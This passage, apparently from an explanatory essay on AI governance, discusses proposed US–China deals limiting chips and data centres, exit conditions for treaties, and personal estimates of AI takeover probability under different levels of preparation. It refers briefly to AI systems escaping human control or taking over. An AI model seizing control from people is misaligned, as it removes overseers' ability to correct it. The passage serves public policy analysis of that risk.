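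Plan A also lets countries keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, they would suddenly be free to use a large stockpile of chips. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down. Each might have a remote switch to do this, or the data centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this.

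The researcher Tom Davidson suggests a simpler deal that would stop the growth in computing power but let software improve. If the deal collapsed, the racers would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that an algorithm, unlike a chip, cannot be destroyed once it has been invented.

### How much does preparation help?

Nobody has measured how fast preparation reduces the risk, so the available figures are personal judgements. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if governments make a very strong effort and 75% if hardly anyone tries. Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, and he gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Both therefore expect preparation to help a great deal, but they also expect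 less of it than they want. The scenario puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5–20%.

Any such sequence also needs a way to decide when preparation is complete. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions, after which a body created at the start would set the conditions for relaxing them. Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

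The conditions would be hard to write. A panel of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen far enough, but governments might not accept its verdict. A list of technical problems to solve would be clearer, but companies with billions at stake would work to satisfy its wording whether or not the result was safe.
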